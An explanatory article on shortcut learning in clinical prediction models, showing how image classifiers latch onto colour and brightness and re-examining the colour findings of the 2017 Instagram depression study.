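# Shortcut learning in clinical prediction: when colour and brightness stand in for the condition

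## What does it mean for a model to use colour or brightness as a shortcut?

Clinical prediction models use data about a person to estimate whether they have a particular illness. Many use images, such as X-rays, photographs of skin, or pictures people post online. For example, a simple classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) could take one posted photo and label the person who posted it "depressed" or "not depressed". If someone posted a photo of a birthday dinner in a dim restaurant, the classifier would label them "depressed" because the average brightness of the photo's pixels is below a cut-off, not because it detected a sad face.

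A brightness cut-off for predicting depression can have some basis in data. *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* (2017) found that photos by people with a history of depression tended to be bluer, darker and greyer than those by healthy participants. But someone who posts a dark photo may be perfectly well, and darkness may have accompanied depression only in that collection of photos. If so, darkness is a **shortcut**, a cue that predicts the right answer in a model's training data but does not reflect the condition, so it may fail on other data. A **marker** is a measurable property that differs because of the condition itself, so it should still accompany the condition in new settings.

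### Colour and brightness as numbers

Average brightness, average colour and the spread of colours are **low-level image statistics**, numbers that a program computes from pixels without recognising what the picture shows. A digital photo stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. The HSV system converts these numbers into hue (which colour), saturation (how vivid) and value, or brightness (how light).

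Take a light brown pixel with red 200, green 150 and blue 100.

- Brightness is the largest of the three numbers divided by 255. Here that is 200/255, or 0.78.
- Saturation is the gap between the largest and smallest numbers, divided by the largest: (200 − 100)/200 = 0.50.
- Hue is an angle on a circle that has red at 0 degrees, green at 120 and blue at 240. When red is the largest number, the angle is 60 × (green − blue)/(largest − smallest), so this pixel has a hue of 60 × 50/100 = 30 degrees, which is orange. When green or blue is the largest, the calculation starts from 120 or 240 degrees and uses the other two numbers.

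A filter is an app preset that changes a photo's colour, contrast or tint. It changes the red, green and blue numbers, and therefore all of this. Some invented edits to the same pixel show how large the changes can be.

| Edit | Red, green, blue | Hue | Saturation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200, 150, 100 | 30° | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Halve every number | 100, 75, 50 | 30° | 0.50 | 0.39 |
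| Add 50 to every number | 250, 200, 150 | 30° | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Less red, more blue | 150, 150, 180 | 240° | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Black and white | 159, 159, 159 | none | 0 | 0.62 |

A modest blue tint changes the hue from orange to blue. In the black-and-white row, the conversion replaces each pixel's three numbers with their weighted average. HSV brightness is the largest of the three numbers, and an average cannot exceed the largest. This kind of black-and-white filter therefore lowers the measured brightness of every coloured pixel, even if the picture looks no darker to a person. Instagram's Inkwell filter turns photos black and white, while its Valencia filter lightens their tint, so a user's choice of filter alone can shift the statistics.

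Hue is hard to average because it is an angle. Hues of 350 and 10 degrees are both red, but their plain average is 180 degrees, which is cyan. The usual fix is to treat each hue as a point on a circle, average the points and take the direction of the result, which gives 0 degrees, or red. Grey pixels have no hue, because their red, green and blue values are equal and the formula would divide by zero. Software often records their hue as 0, the number for red. In a photo that is half pure blue and half grey, the plain average is then 120 degrees, which is green, although no pixel in the photo is green. The Instagram study used pixel-level averages of hue and read higher values as bluer. On a straight scale, that would make a crimson pixel at 350 degrees count as bluer than a pure blue pixel at 240.

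### Labels and scores

To learn a cut-off, a model needs examples with **labels**. A label is the answer the model should give for an image. The label "depressed" may come from a clinician's diagnosis, a questionnaire or sometimes another model's prediction. In *What Twitter Profile and Posted Images Reveal About Depression and Anxiety*, Guntuku, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues (2019) built a model that predicts survey-reported depression from language, using 28,749 Facebook users. They checked it on 887 Twitter users who had taken the surveys. They then used it to predict depression in 4,132 other users from their language, and looked for image features associated with those predictions, which served as the labels.

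*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) offers a useful check on any label, which is to ask whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A biopsy result would stay the same, but a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", reached by looking at the picture, might well change. A model trained on such verdicts learns partly how dermatologists respond to pictures.

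Developers usually split their labelled images at random. They fit the model to the **training data** and keep the **test data** aside, to measure how it does on images it has not seen. Plain accuracy on those images can mislead. If 95% of them belong to healthy people, a model that always outputs "healthy" is 95% accurate. More informative measures are these:

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags.
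- **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the model leaves unflagged.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged people who have the condition.
- The **base rate** is the share of people in a population who have the condition.

Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The Instagram study took its benchmark from a meta-analysis of general practitioners who diagnosed depression without questionnaires. Of the 50,371 patients, 21.9% were depressed. The doctors recognised depression in 42% of these patients and correctly ruled it out in 81% of the others. Among 1,000 such patients, they would flag about 92 with depression and 148 without it, a precision of 38%. If only 5% of patients were depressed and the doctors performed the same, precision would drop to about 10%.

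### Why a shortcut passes the test

When a dataset is split at random, the training and test data share the same accidental patterns. If the ill people in the dataset happened to own worse cameras, the same will be true in both sets. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. The paper uses this idea to connect failures that researchers had long discussed under other names, such as dataset bias or the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading people's faces.

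One demonstration used a small neural network and pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned to classify by position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller than the stars, and that count is a low-level image statistic much like average brightness. If the test images share the training layout, a good score doesn't show whether the network used shape, position or pixel count.

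Shortcut learning differs from overfitting, in which a model fits peculiarities of individual training images and so does badly on held-back images from the same source. A model that uses a shortcut does well on those images, and many researchers look no further. Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, in *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, reviewed 173 papers and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcut learning nor report on it.

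### Three routes from a diagnosis to a dark photo

Whether darkness is a marker or a shortcut depends on how it became associated with the diagnosis. The causal analysis by Castro and colleagues allows for three ways this association can arise, and they can occur together.

A condition can change the image itself. Melanoma alters the look of the skin, so the colour of a lesion carries information about the disease. Depression might work similarly if it kept people indoors in the evening or drew them to greyer scenes, in which case darkness in an image would be a candidate marker.

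A cue can result from the disease and still be a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (Lin, Weng and colleagues, 2024) lists chest tubes among the known shortcuts in X-rays. The tube is a common treatment for a collapsed lung, so its presence is linked to the disease, but the undiagnosed patients a detector ought to find don't have one yet. Photos have a version of this problem, since people who know their diagnosis may choose gloomy pictures to express it. A cue that results from the diagnosis can be missing in people who haven't been diagnosed.

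**A third factor changes both.** Suppose younger users prefer dim, bluish photos and also have higher rates of depression. Dark photos and depression will then occur together even if depression doesn't affect anyone's photos, and the classifier is in effect estimating age. Age is a **confounder**, a factor linked to both the image property and the label. Guntuku and colleagues controlled for demographics for this kind of reason when they related images to depression. Hospitals produce the same pattern because their scanners and protocols give images a distinctive style, and a specialist cancer hospital sees more cancer than a community one.

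According to *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), neural networks can exploit imaging cues that are not obvious to humans, and age, sex and race have served as unintended predictors of clinical labels. Machine-learning papers often call the shortcut a "confounder", which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) advises against. In the example, age is the confounder and darkness is the shortcut.

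**Data collection links brightness to the condition.** The link can exist only in the sample. Imagine 1,000 people, 200 of them depressed, where half of the depressed people and half of the healthy people post dark photos. A research team recruits all 200 depressed people through clinics. It recruits healthy volunteers from a photography forum where everyone posts bright photos, so it gets only the 400 healthy people whose photos are bright. In this sample, every dark photo belongs to a depressed person, and the rule "dark means depressed" has 50% sensitivity and perfect specificity and precision. Applied to all 1,000 people, the rule flags 100 depressed people and 400 healthy ones. Its precision falls to 20%, the same as the base rate, so the people it flags are no more likely to be depressed than people chosen at random.

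This is a form of selection bias that statisticians call Berkson's paradox. It arises when both the image property and the condition affect who enters the data. Castro and colleagues expect it in carefully curated benchmark datasets, for example. Recruiting more people in the same way would not help, because every new healthy volunteer would also have bright photos.

### Real, useful and still a shortcut

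The link in the recruitment example disappears in the whole population. Links produced by a confounder can be more stable. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. The moon's phase affects both the range of the tides and the brightness of the night, so a model could predict tides fairly well from night-time brightness, even though lighting a beach with lamps would not change the tides. Statisticians call such a correlation spurious because neither thing causes the other, but it is real, and it is stable because the moon's phase keeps affecting both.

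Only 12 of the 287 machine-learning papers that Bell and Wang analysed used a causal definition of "spurious". The most common test, used in 126 papers, was whether the correlation holds on new data, while 104 papers used the feature's relevance to the task. These two tests can give different results for dark photos. If age explains the whole link between darkness and depression, darkness is irrelevant to depression, but it may keep predicting it for as long as the same kinds of people use the same app in the same way. Someone could then reasonably use darkness to estimate how many of the app's current users are depressed, but a doctor could not reasonably use it to assess one patient, who might be a sixty-year-old who likes dim restaurants.

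Shortcuts can become unreliable when the data change, which researchers call distribution shift. The correlation between colour or brightness and the condition may weaken or reverse. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) illustrates the problem with a correlation that is positive in the training data and negative in the test data. In that case, a model that relies on the shortcut can do worse than one that guesses.

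Geirhos and colleagues cite a case that shows how useful a shortcut can look before it fails. A classifier successfully detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost perfectly, for instance from a metal token on the scan. Because some hospitals had much more pneumonia than others, identifying the hospital was enough to make reasonably good predictions. The classifier performed surprisingly poorly on scans from new hospitals.

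## Why do image models learn colour and brightness so readily?

The pneumonia classifier learned to recognise the hospital, even though every X-ray it trained on showed the patient's lungs. Signs of pneumonia in the lungs should match the diagnosis more often than the hospital does, so how often a cue matches the label cannot be the only thing that decides which cue a model learns. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's **predictivity**, which is how often it points to the right label in the training data, from its **availability**, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

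Brightness is easy for a model to extract from a photo because exposure changes every pixel at once, and the model can measure brightness by adding up the pixel values. A small lesion changes few pixels, and the model has to combine them in a particular way to tell the lesion from a freckle.

### Two cues in a tiny model

A logistic model multiplies each cue by a weight, adds the results and turns the total into a probability. A positive total means "ill" and a negative one means "healthy". Suppose the labels are +1 for ill and −1 for healthy, and the model receives two cues:

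- The colour cue is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the label in 90% of images.
- The lesion cue is +0.2 or −0.2, and its sign always matches the label.

Both weights start at zero. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then repeatedly changes each weight in the direction that reduces the model's error, and the gradient sets the size of the change. With the usual error measure, called log-loss, each image contributes this amount to a weight's gradient (ignoring a minus sign):

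label × cue × (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label, and it starts at 0.5 for every image. For colour, label × cue is +1 in 90% of images and −1 in the rest, which averages 0.8, so the initial gradient is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For the lesion, label × cue is always 0.2, so the initial gradient is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

If the first update adds these gradients to the weights, colour contributes 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 to the output and the lesion contributes 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Colour's contribution is 20 times larger, although the cue itself is only five times larger. A cue's size affects its contribution twice, once in the gradient and again when the model multiplies the cue by its weight. Size alone would make colour's contribution 25 times larger, but colour is sometimes wrong, which reduces the factor to 20. After this update, the model follows colour in every image and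 is 90% accurate.

The lesion cue could correct the other 10%, but its gradient shrinks because 1 − *p* falls as the model assigns higher probability to correct answers. Trained by itself, the colour weight would settle near 2.2, where the model gives 90% probability to the class that colour indicates. At that weight, 1 − *p* is 0.1 for images where colour indicates the correct class and 0.9 for the rest. The lesion's gradient is then 0.2 × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.036, about a third of its starting value. The lesion is as visible as before, but each image that can be classified correctly by colour contributes only a fifth as much to the lesion's gradient as it did at first.

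If every update again adds the full gradient, the lesion cue takes roughly 250 updates to outweigh colour in the images where the two disagree. Accuracy stays at 90% until then, so a developer who stops training earlier gets a model that classifies images by colour.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2018 paper, named this effect gradient starvation. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates it with a small neural network trained to separate two classes of points on a plane. At first no straight line could separate the classes, and the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line was enough, and the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training did not change this, and neither did several standard techniques against overfitting.

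### Why longer training may not help

The two-cue model eventually learns the lesion because it has no other way to fit the last 10% of images. Real images contain other details that a model can use to fit them. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a similar linear model on 1,000 examples. Its inputs were a cue that was always right, a shortcut ten times larger that was right 90% of the time, and 298 inputs of random noise.

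After 50,000 passes through the data, the model classified every training example correctly. On test data in which the shortcut was wrong 90% of the time, its accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing. The model had used the shortcut for the training examples it explained. For the remaining 100 or so, it used a combination of noise inputs that happened to fit, so there were no training errors left that learning the reliable cue could have corrected.

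Puli and colleagues attribute this to the solution that log-loss favours. When a linear model can separate the classes perfectly, long training moves it towards the rule with the largest margin, which is the distance from the class boundary to the closest training examples. A large cue needs only a small weight to achieve a given margin, which favours its use. They proved that if the shortcut is strong and large enough, and there are enough noise inputs, the model will depend more on the shortcut than on the cue that predicts the class perfectly. This can happen even when the model has fewer weights than training examples.

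Clinical image collections seem closer to this experiment than to the two-cue model. A photo contains thousands of pixel values, while a study may include only a few hundred patients, so a network has plenty of accidental detail it can use to memorise the exceptions.

### Which cue wins when all are equally good?

In the examples so far, someone chose how large to make each cue. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) instead tested which cues networks prefer when every cue predicts the label perfectly. The images showed simple objects of varying colour, size, shape and orientation on a black background. In the training images, these properties always changed together. For example, every image in one class might show a small red square and every image in another a large blue ellipse. A network could therefore reach full accuracy using any one property.

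The test images mixed the properties freely. If a network put a large red ellipse in the same class as the small red squares, it was using colour.

The experimenters tested three kinds of network: a plain feedforward network, a convolutional network called ResNet-20, which scans an image with small filters, and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. All three relied on colour far more than on any other property. In the feedforward network and the transformer, the predictions matched colour almost 100% of the time and matched the other properties at the chance rate of one in three. ResNet-20 relied less heavily on colour and also used size, shape and orientation, in decreasing order. The order stayed much the same over ten runs with different starting weights. When the experimenters removed colour as a usable cue, size took its place.

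Scimeca and colleagues attribute the order to the complexity of each cue. They looked for the smallest version of ResNet-20 that could learn to sort the training images by one property with less than 1% error.

| Property | Adjustable weights needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | More than 273,000 |

This ranking matches the order of preference. Their explanation relies on earlier theory about **simplicity bias**, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules. Far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones, so training is more likely to arrive at a simple one. To test this, they took networks that relied on shape, size or orientation, disturbed their weights and resumed training. After larger disturbances, these networks shifted towards relying on colour. Networks that started out relying on colour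 mostly returned to it.

Simplicity bias usually helps because simple rules often work well on new data from the same source, but it becomes a problem when the simplest rule is a shortcut.

The shapes were pure white, red, green or blue, so colour was about as easy to detect as possible. A slight difference in tint between two groups of patients is a much weaker signal. The same team also tested photographs of faces, where networks relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. The team interprets this as reliance on skin colour, but ethnicity labels also reflect facial features, so the face experiment is weaker evidence about colour than the shape experiment.

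### When the more reliable cue is harder to read

In studies of depression or skin cancer, the cue that reflects the condition is usually more reliable, but the shortcut is easier to read. Hermann and colleagues created this conflict artificially, using datasets in which a core cue was right 90% of the time and a shortcut was larger but right less often. Even the best possible statistical classifier for such data would make some use of the shortcut, so they compared each network with that classifier and counted only the extra reliance as bias.

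When both cues were right 90% of the time, the networks preferred the larger one. If the shortcut was sufficiently larger than the other cue, they preferred it even when it was less reliable. For instance, a shortcut that was 64 times larger and right 85% of the time biased the networks, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks.

In a version with images, each picture contained a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. The cues differed in availability only by how many pixels each object covered. ResNet-18, another convolutional network, relied too much on the circle when the circle was four times larger than the square, even when it was the less reliable cue. A colour filter covers the whole picture, so by this measure it is far more available than a lesion.

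Hermann and colleagues also used photographs of land birds and waterbirds on land or water backgrounds. The bird predicted the correct label 99% of the time, but networks still used the background more than its predictive value justified. Turning the backgrounds grey improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong habitat, as did enlarging the birds or removing parts of the background. The effect of the grey backgrounds is fairly direct evidence that colour makes an irrelevant region easier to learn from, although grey backgrounds still differ in brightness and texture.

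In their theory, a small network with one nonlinear layer relies more on the cue with the larger product *a* × *μ*, where *a* is the cue's size and *μ* measures how far apart its average values are in the two classes. A cue that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.28, and one that is right 85% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.04. The network therefore relies more on the less reliable cue once that cue is more than about 1.24 times the size of the other. The rule predicts which cue the network will rely on more, but not by how much.

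### Are linear models immune?

In the same theory, linear models show no such bias, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The results differ partly because Hermann and colleagues call a model unbiased if it relies on the shortcut no more than the best classifier for the data would, and that classifier may use the shortcut heavily. They also trained with squared error instead of log-loss, and their proof assumes that images within each class barely vary.

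Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, drop the assumption of small variation. They split what a network learns into separate patterns. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, λ, that sets how fast the network learns it. After training time *t*, the remaining error on a pattern is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. If one pattern's eigenvalue is 20 times another's, its error has fallen to 5% of its starting value when the other's is still at 86%. In their linear model, patterns shared by many training images have larger eigenvalues, so the model first learns a shortcut that fits most images.

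The shortcut also keeps more influence after training ends. For groups of images that point in unrelated directions, the final weight on a group's pattern is

π*m* / (σ² + π*m*²)

where π is the group's share of the images, *m* is the strength of its pattern and σ² is the variation within groups. Suppose ill people's dark photos make up 45% of a dataset and their bright photos make up 5%. With *m* and σ² both equal to 1, the dark photos' pattern gets a weight of 0.31 and the bright photos' pattern gets 0.05. If the photos within each group were nearly identical, with σ² = 0.01, the weights would be 0.98 and 0.83. So the rare group loses most of its influence only when photos vary a lot, as people's photos do.

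This result holds for squared error, which does not favour the largest margin. Lim and colleagues conclude that the preference for large margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. A penalty that discourages large margins can therefore leave the shortcut in place.

### Averages before shapes

The order in which networks learn also favours brightness and colour. When a linear model starts with all its weights at zero, the first gradient for each pixel is proportional to the difference between that pixel's average values in the two classes. The first weights it learns are therefore, in effect, the average picture from an ill person minus the average picture from a healthy one.

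Suppose two invented datasets contain images of 10,000 pixels. In one, ill people's images are darker by 0.05 at every pixel. In the other, a lesion changes the same 400 pixels by 0.2 in each ill person's image. After the first update, each cue's effect on the output is proportional to the sum of the squared differences, which is 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 for the darkness and 400 × 0.2² = 16 for the lesion. If the lesion's position varies between images, averaging spreads the difference over many pixels and makes its effect much smaller, whereas the darkness is not weakened because it covers every pixel.

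In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) tested whether deep networks also start by learning such simple statistics. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as birds and trucks. For each class they computed the average value of every pixel and how the pixels vary together. They then generated artificial images that matched these statistics but contained no recognisable objects.

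For about the first 50 updates, a ResNet-18 trained on the artificial images did as well on real photographs as one trained on real photographs. The first network did worse after that. With more realistic artificial images, which also copied finer structure, the two networks did equally well for about 1,000 or 2,000 updates. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order of learning in a vision transformer.

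Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on ordinary photographs and testing them on edited ones. One edit adjusted an image's pixel values to match those typical of another class. When they edited a photo of a Pekinese dog to match goldfish pictures in this way, its fur turned reddish and the grass became a little darker, but a person would still see a dog.

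Early in training, the networks often assigned the edited images to the class their new pixel values came from. On CIFAR-10, the effect appeared between roughly 16 and 4,096 updates and peaked at 512. A stronger edit, which also changed how pixels vary together, made one network choose the new class more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. Network size made little difference.

By the end of training, after about 65,000 updates, the networks had lost most of this sensitivity and had learned finer structure that identified the objects better. Early reliance on averages can therefore be temporary. But in a clinical dataset where brightness separates most of the ill people from the healthy ones, gradient starvation makes a network less likely to learn finer structure.

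### Transformers, pretraining and texture

Developers of medical models often start from a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, such as ImageNet. This **pretraining** might make shapes as available to the network as colours. Refinetti and colleagues found that a pretrained ResNet-18 learned faster and ended up more accurate, but still learned simple statistics first. In the bird experiments, Hermann and colleagues froze a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained only a new final layer. Pretraining helped, but changes to the background still affected how much the network relied on the background.

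Lim and colleagues measured availability directly in a pretrained ResNet-18, using bird photographs and pictures of celebrities. In both collections, the shortcut was more available than the correct label, and the network's predictions were closer to the shortcut than to the label. The researchers warn that their measure can miss some shortcuts and that their theory strictly applies only to linear models and extremely wide networks. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 have roughly 11 and 26 million adjustable weights, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger pretrained models now in use.

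Newer architectures do not remove the problem by themselves. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared a vision transformer with a ResNet-50 on breast ultrasound images. The transformer could classify images reliably while giving the most importance to areas outside the lesion, but the ResNet-50 tended to focus on the lesion. The comparison relies on example images and concerns location, not colour, so it does not show that transformers are generally worse.

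Networks also do not always rely most on colour. Hermann and colleagues cite several studies in which convolutional networks trained on ImageNet classified objects mainly by texture. Such a network might mistake a hairless cat for an elephant because the cat's skin is wrinkled. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Many earlier tests combined the shape of one object with the texture of another and recorded which of the two matched the network's classification. Burgert and colleagues instead suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time. They found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline, and that newer training methods and architectures could greatly reduce this reliance.

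They also found that the main cue models use depends on the field. Models for everyday photographs relied more on shape, models for satellite and aerial images on texture, and models for medical images on colour. This fits the distinction between availability and predictivity. Colour is easy to read in a photo of a car but nearly useless for recognising one, because cars come in every colour. In medical images colour is often informative and sometimes a genuine marker of the condition, so a model that relies on it has not necessarily learned a shortcut.

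A model's reliance on a shortcut also depends on how strongly the shortcut is linked to the diagnosis in the training data, as Müller and Berens found in their 2026 tests on chest X-rays and eye scans. A model may detect brightness easily but make little use of it if images of ill and healthy people are equally bright.

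## What did the Instagram depression study measure and find?

Andrew Reece, then a graduate student at Harvard, and Christopher Danforth, a mathematician at the University of Vermont, published the best-known study of depression and photo colour, *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression*, in 2017. Photos from depressed and healthy people were almost equally bright, but Reece and Danforth still found a difference. They claimed in the abstract that their models outperformed general practitioners at recognising depression. The paper came 17th in that year's Altmetric ranking, which counts how often the press and social media mention research, and roughly 250 news outlets covered it, according to the University of Vermont.

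### Who took part

Reece and Danforth collected their data between February and April 2016 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. They accepted only workers with US IP addresses and a good record on earlier tasks. Of the 509 people who began the survey, 221 refused to share their Instagram data.

The study counted participants as depressed if they reported a clinical diagnosis of depression and scored at least 22 out of 60 on the CES-D, a questionnaire about recent symptoms. Of the 84 people with a diagnosis who completed the survey, 71 reached this cut-off. The article first stated the rule backwards, as excluding anyone who scored 22 or more, and Reece and Danforth (2017) corrected this in an erratum.

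The 95 healthy participants reported never having been diagnosed with depression. The supplement describes no symptom questionnaire for this group, so a few may have had undiagnosed depression. The two groups had similar average ages (28.8 years for the depressed participants and 30.7 for the healthy ones), but the researchers recorded gender only for the healthy group.

All participants shared their whole posting history, 43,950 photos in total. Some people posted far more than others, so the average was 265 photos per person while the median was about 122. Depressed participants made up 43% of the group and posted 56% of the photos.

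### From photos to user-days

The CES-D score measured how people felt in early 2016, but their photos went back years. Nearly all the first diagnoses dated from 2013 to 2015. Every photo from a depressed participant got the label "depressed", even if the person had been well when they posted it.

Reece and Danforth grouped photos into **user-days**, each combining everything one person posted on one day. They thought a single photo was too fine a unit, and that a whole posting history shouldn't count as one observation because nobody with a diagnosis is depressed at every moment. The data contained 24,713 user-days, averaging 1.8 photos each, of which 13,230 (53.5%) came from depressed participants. Grouping photos by day doesn't solve the labelling problem, since a depressed participant's good days are still labelled "depressed".

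The researchers computed nine measures for each user-day. Three were average hue, saturation and brightness, chosen because earlier psychological studies linked dark and grey colours to low mood and found that depressed people preferred them. The other six covered filters, faces, posting frequency, comments and likes. A simple program detected the faces. In a hand check of 400 photos, it was right only about 60% of the time when it reported a face.

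### How large were the differences?

The supplement to the preprint of *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression* gives the average and standard deviation of each measure. The standard deviation is the typical spread of values around their average, so dividing the difference between two groups' averages by it shows how large that difference is compared with the ordinary variation within the groups. In the table, a minus sign means that the depressed group had the lower average.

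| Measure per user-day | Depressed | Healthy | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (0 to 1) | 0.345 | 0.338 | 0.04 |
| Saturation (0 to 1) | 0.338 | 0.347 | −0.06 |
| Brightness (0 to 1) | 0.535 | 0.547 | −0.08 |
| Photos posted | 1.875 | 1.667 | 0.11 |
| Photos with a filter | 0.829 | 0.871 | −0.03 |
| Photos with a face | 0.769 | 0.615 | 0.15 |
| Faces per photo | 0.631 | 0.623 | 0.01 |
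| Comments | 1.077 | 0.992 | 0.04 |
| Likes | 16.2 | 18.9 | −0.08 |

All three colour gaps are below a tenth of a standard deviation. The brightness gap of 0.012 is about three steps on the 0-to-255 scale of a digital photo, which a person would be unlikely to notice. If brightness follows a bell curve in both groups, photos from a random user-day in the depressed group will be darker than those from a random user-day in the other group about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance.

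The depressed group's photos were not necessarily "bluer". The two groups' average hues were 124 and 122 degrees on the colour circle, which are both green and about 2.5 degrees apart. The photos themselves need not have been green, since a plain average of different hues can be green. The depressed group's slightly higher average could come from more blue in their pictures or from less orange. If the software recorded the hue of grey pixels as 0, which is red, each black-and-white photo also pulled the average towards red, however gloomy it looked.

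Reece and Danforth then entered all nine measures into a logistic regression, the same kind of model as in the two-cue example. Their Bayesian version gives a range of plausible values for each weight. They used "uninformative" priors, which build in almost no assumptions about the weights. They reported a 99% probability that each weight differed from zero. The weights were 0.325 for hue, −0.602 for saturation and −0.572 for brightness, and the description "bluer, darker and greyer" comes from their signs.

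These weights look large because they apply to a change from 0 to 1, which for brightness means going from a black picture to the brightest possible one. A more realistic increase of one standard deviation, or 0.14, multiplies the odds of depression by e^(−0.572 × 0.14), which is 0.92. If a user-day had a 53.5% chance of coming from a depressed person, the increase would lower it to about 51.5%.

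The researchers still found strong evidence, by their own standard, that the measures had some connection to the label. Compared with a model that ignored all nine measures, their regression had a Bayes factor of 157.5, where anything above 100 counts as "decisive". With 24,713 observations, even a tiny gap can be distinguished from chance. The brightness gap is between six and seven times its standard error if every user-day is independent. But the user-days come from only 166 people, and one person's photos tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

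A regression weight can also have the opposite sign from the difference between the group averages. Depressed people averaged slightly more faces per photo than the other group, 0.631 against 0.623, but according to the article they posted fewer, which might mean that they socialised in smaller groups. The weight is negative only when the regression accounts for the other measures, including the number of photos with a face, which was higher in the depressed group. Among user-days with the same number of such photos, those of depressed people tended to have fewer faces per photo.

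### Inkwell and Valencia

Depressed participants filtered about 44% of the photos they posted, and healthy participants about 52%. Depressed participants most over-used Inkwell, the black-and-white filter, while healthy participants most over-used Valencia, which lightens a photo's tint.

A group "over-used" a filter if it used that filter more than expected, assuming filter choice had nothing to do with depression. Under that assumption, the depressed group's share of Inkwell photos would match its share of all filtered photos. The researchers compared the expected and actual numbers for each filter. A filter can be over-used without being common, so these results don't show which filter either group used most. In a blog post about *Instagram photos reveal predictive markers of depression*, however, the researchers called Inkwell the most popular filter among depressed users and Valencia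 the most popular among healthy ones.

The chi-squared test gave a value of 907.84, with a probability of around 10^−163 that chance alone would produce so large a difference. That calculation treats each filter choice as independent, but one person can apply Inkwell to hundreds of photos. The association was also modest. If the test covered all 43,950 photos, Cramér's V, which measures the strength of an association from 0 to 1, was about 0.14.

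Filter choice could still matter a lot for the colour results because the gaps between the groups are so small. A black-and-white photo has a saturation of zero, and the healthy group's average was 0.347. If the groups' other photos were equally vivid, 26 more black-and-white photos per 1,000 in the depressed group would produce the whole saturation gap of 0.009. The "greyer" finding could then reflect occasional use of one filter rather than a general preference for muted scenes.

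### Photos from before the diagnosis

People who know their diagnosis may choose pictures to express it, so Reece and Danforth ran a second analysis that limited the depressed participants' photos to those posted before their first diagnosis and kept the healthy participants' full histories. This left 18,513 user-days, 7,030 (38%) of them from the depressed group.

The researchers concluded that signs of depression were visible before diagnosis, but the three colour measures did not behave alike:

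| Measure | Depressed, before diagnosis | Healthy | Regression weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.360 | 0.338 | 0.802 |
| Saturation | 0.348 | 0.347 | −0.271 |
| Brightness | 0.534 | 0.547 | −0.209 |

The hue gap was three times as large as in the full data, at about 8 degrees or 0.14 standard deviations. The brightness gap hardly changed, but the regression weight for brightness shrank by more than half, and the researchers' confidence that the weight differed from zero fell from 99% to 90%. Posting frequency, which had predicted depression in the full data, no longer did.

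Before diagnosis, depressed people's photos were slightly more saturated than healthy people's, yet the regression weight for saturation was negative because the measures are correlated. In these data, photos with a higher hue value or lower brightness tended to be more saturated, and the depressed group's photos had both. Those two differences alone would predict saturation about 0.006 higher than the healthy group's, but it was only 0.001 higher. The negative weight therefore reflects that the depressed group's photos were less saturated than others of similar hue and brightness.

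The same figures imply averages for the depressed participants' remaining 6,200 user-days, from diagnosis onwards. Saturation was about 0.327, clearly below the healthy group's 0.347. Hue was about 0.328, lower than the healthy group's 0.338 and so redder on the study's scale. Brightness was about 0.536. The higher hue in the combined "bluer and greyer" result therefore comes from photos taken before diagnosis, and the lower saturation from photos taken afterwards.

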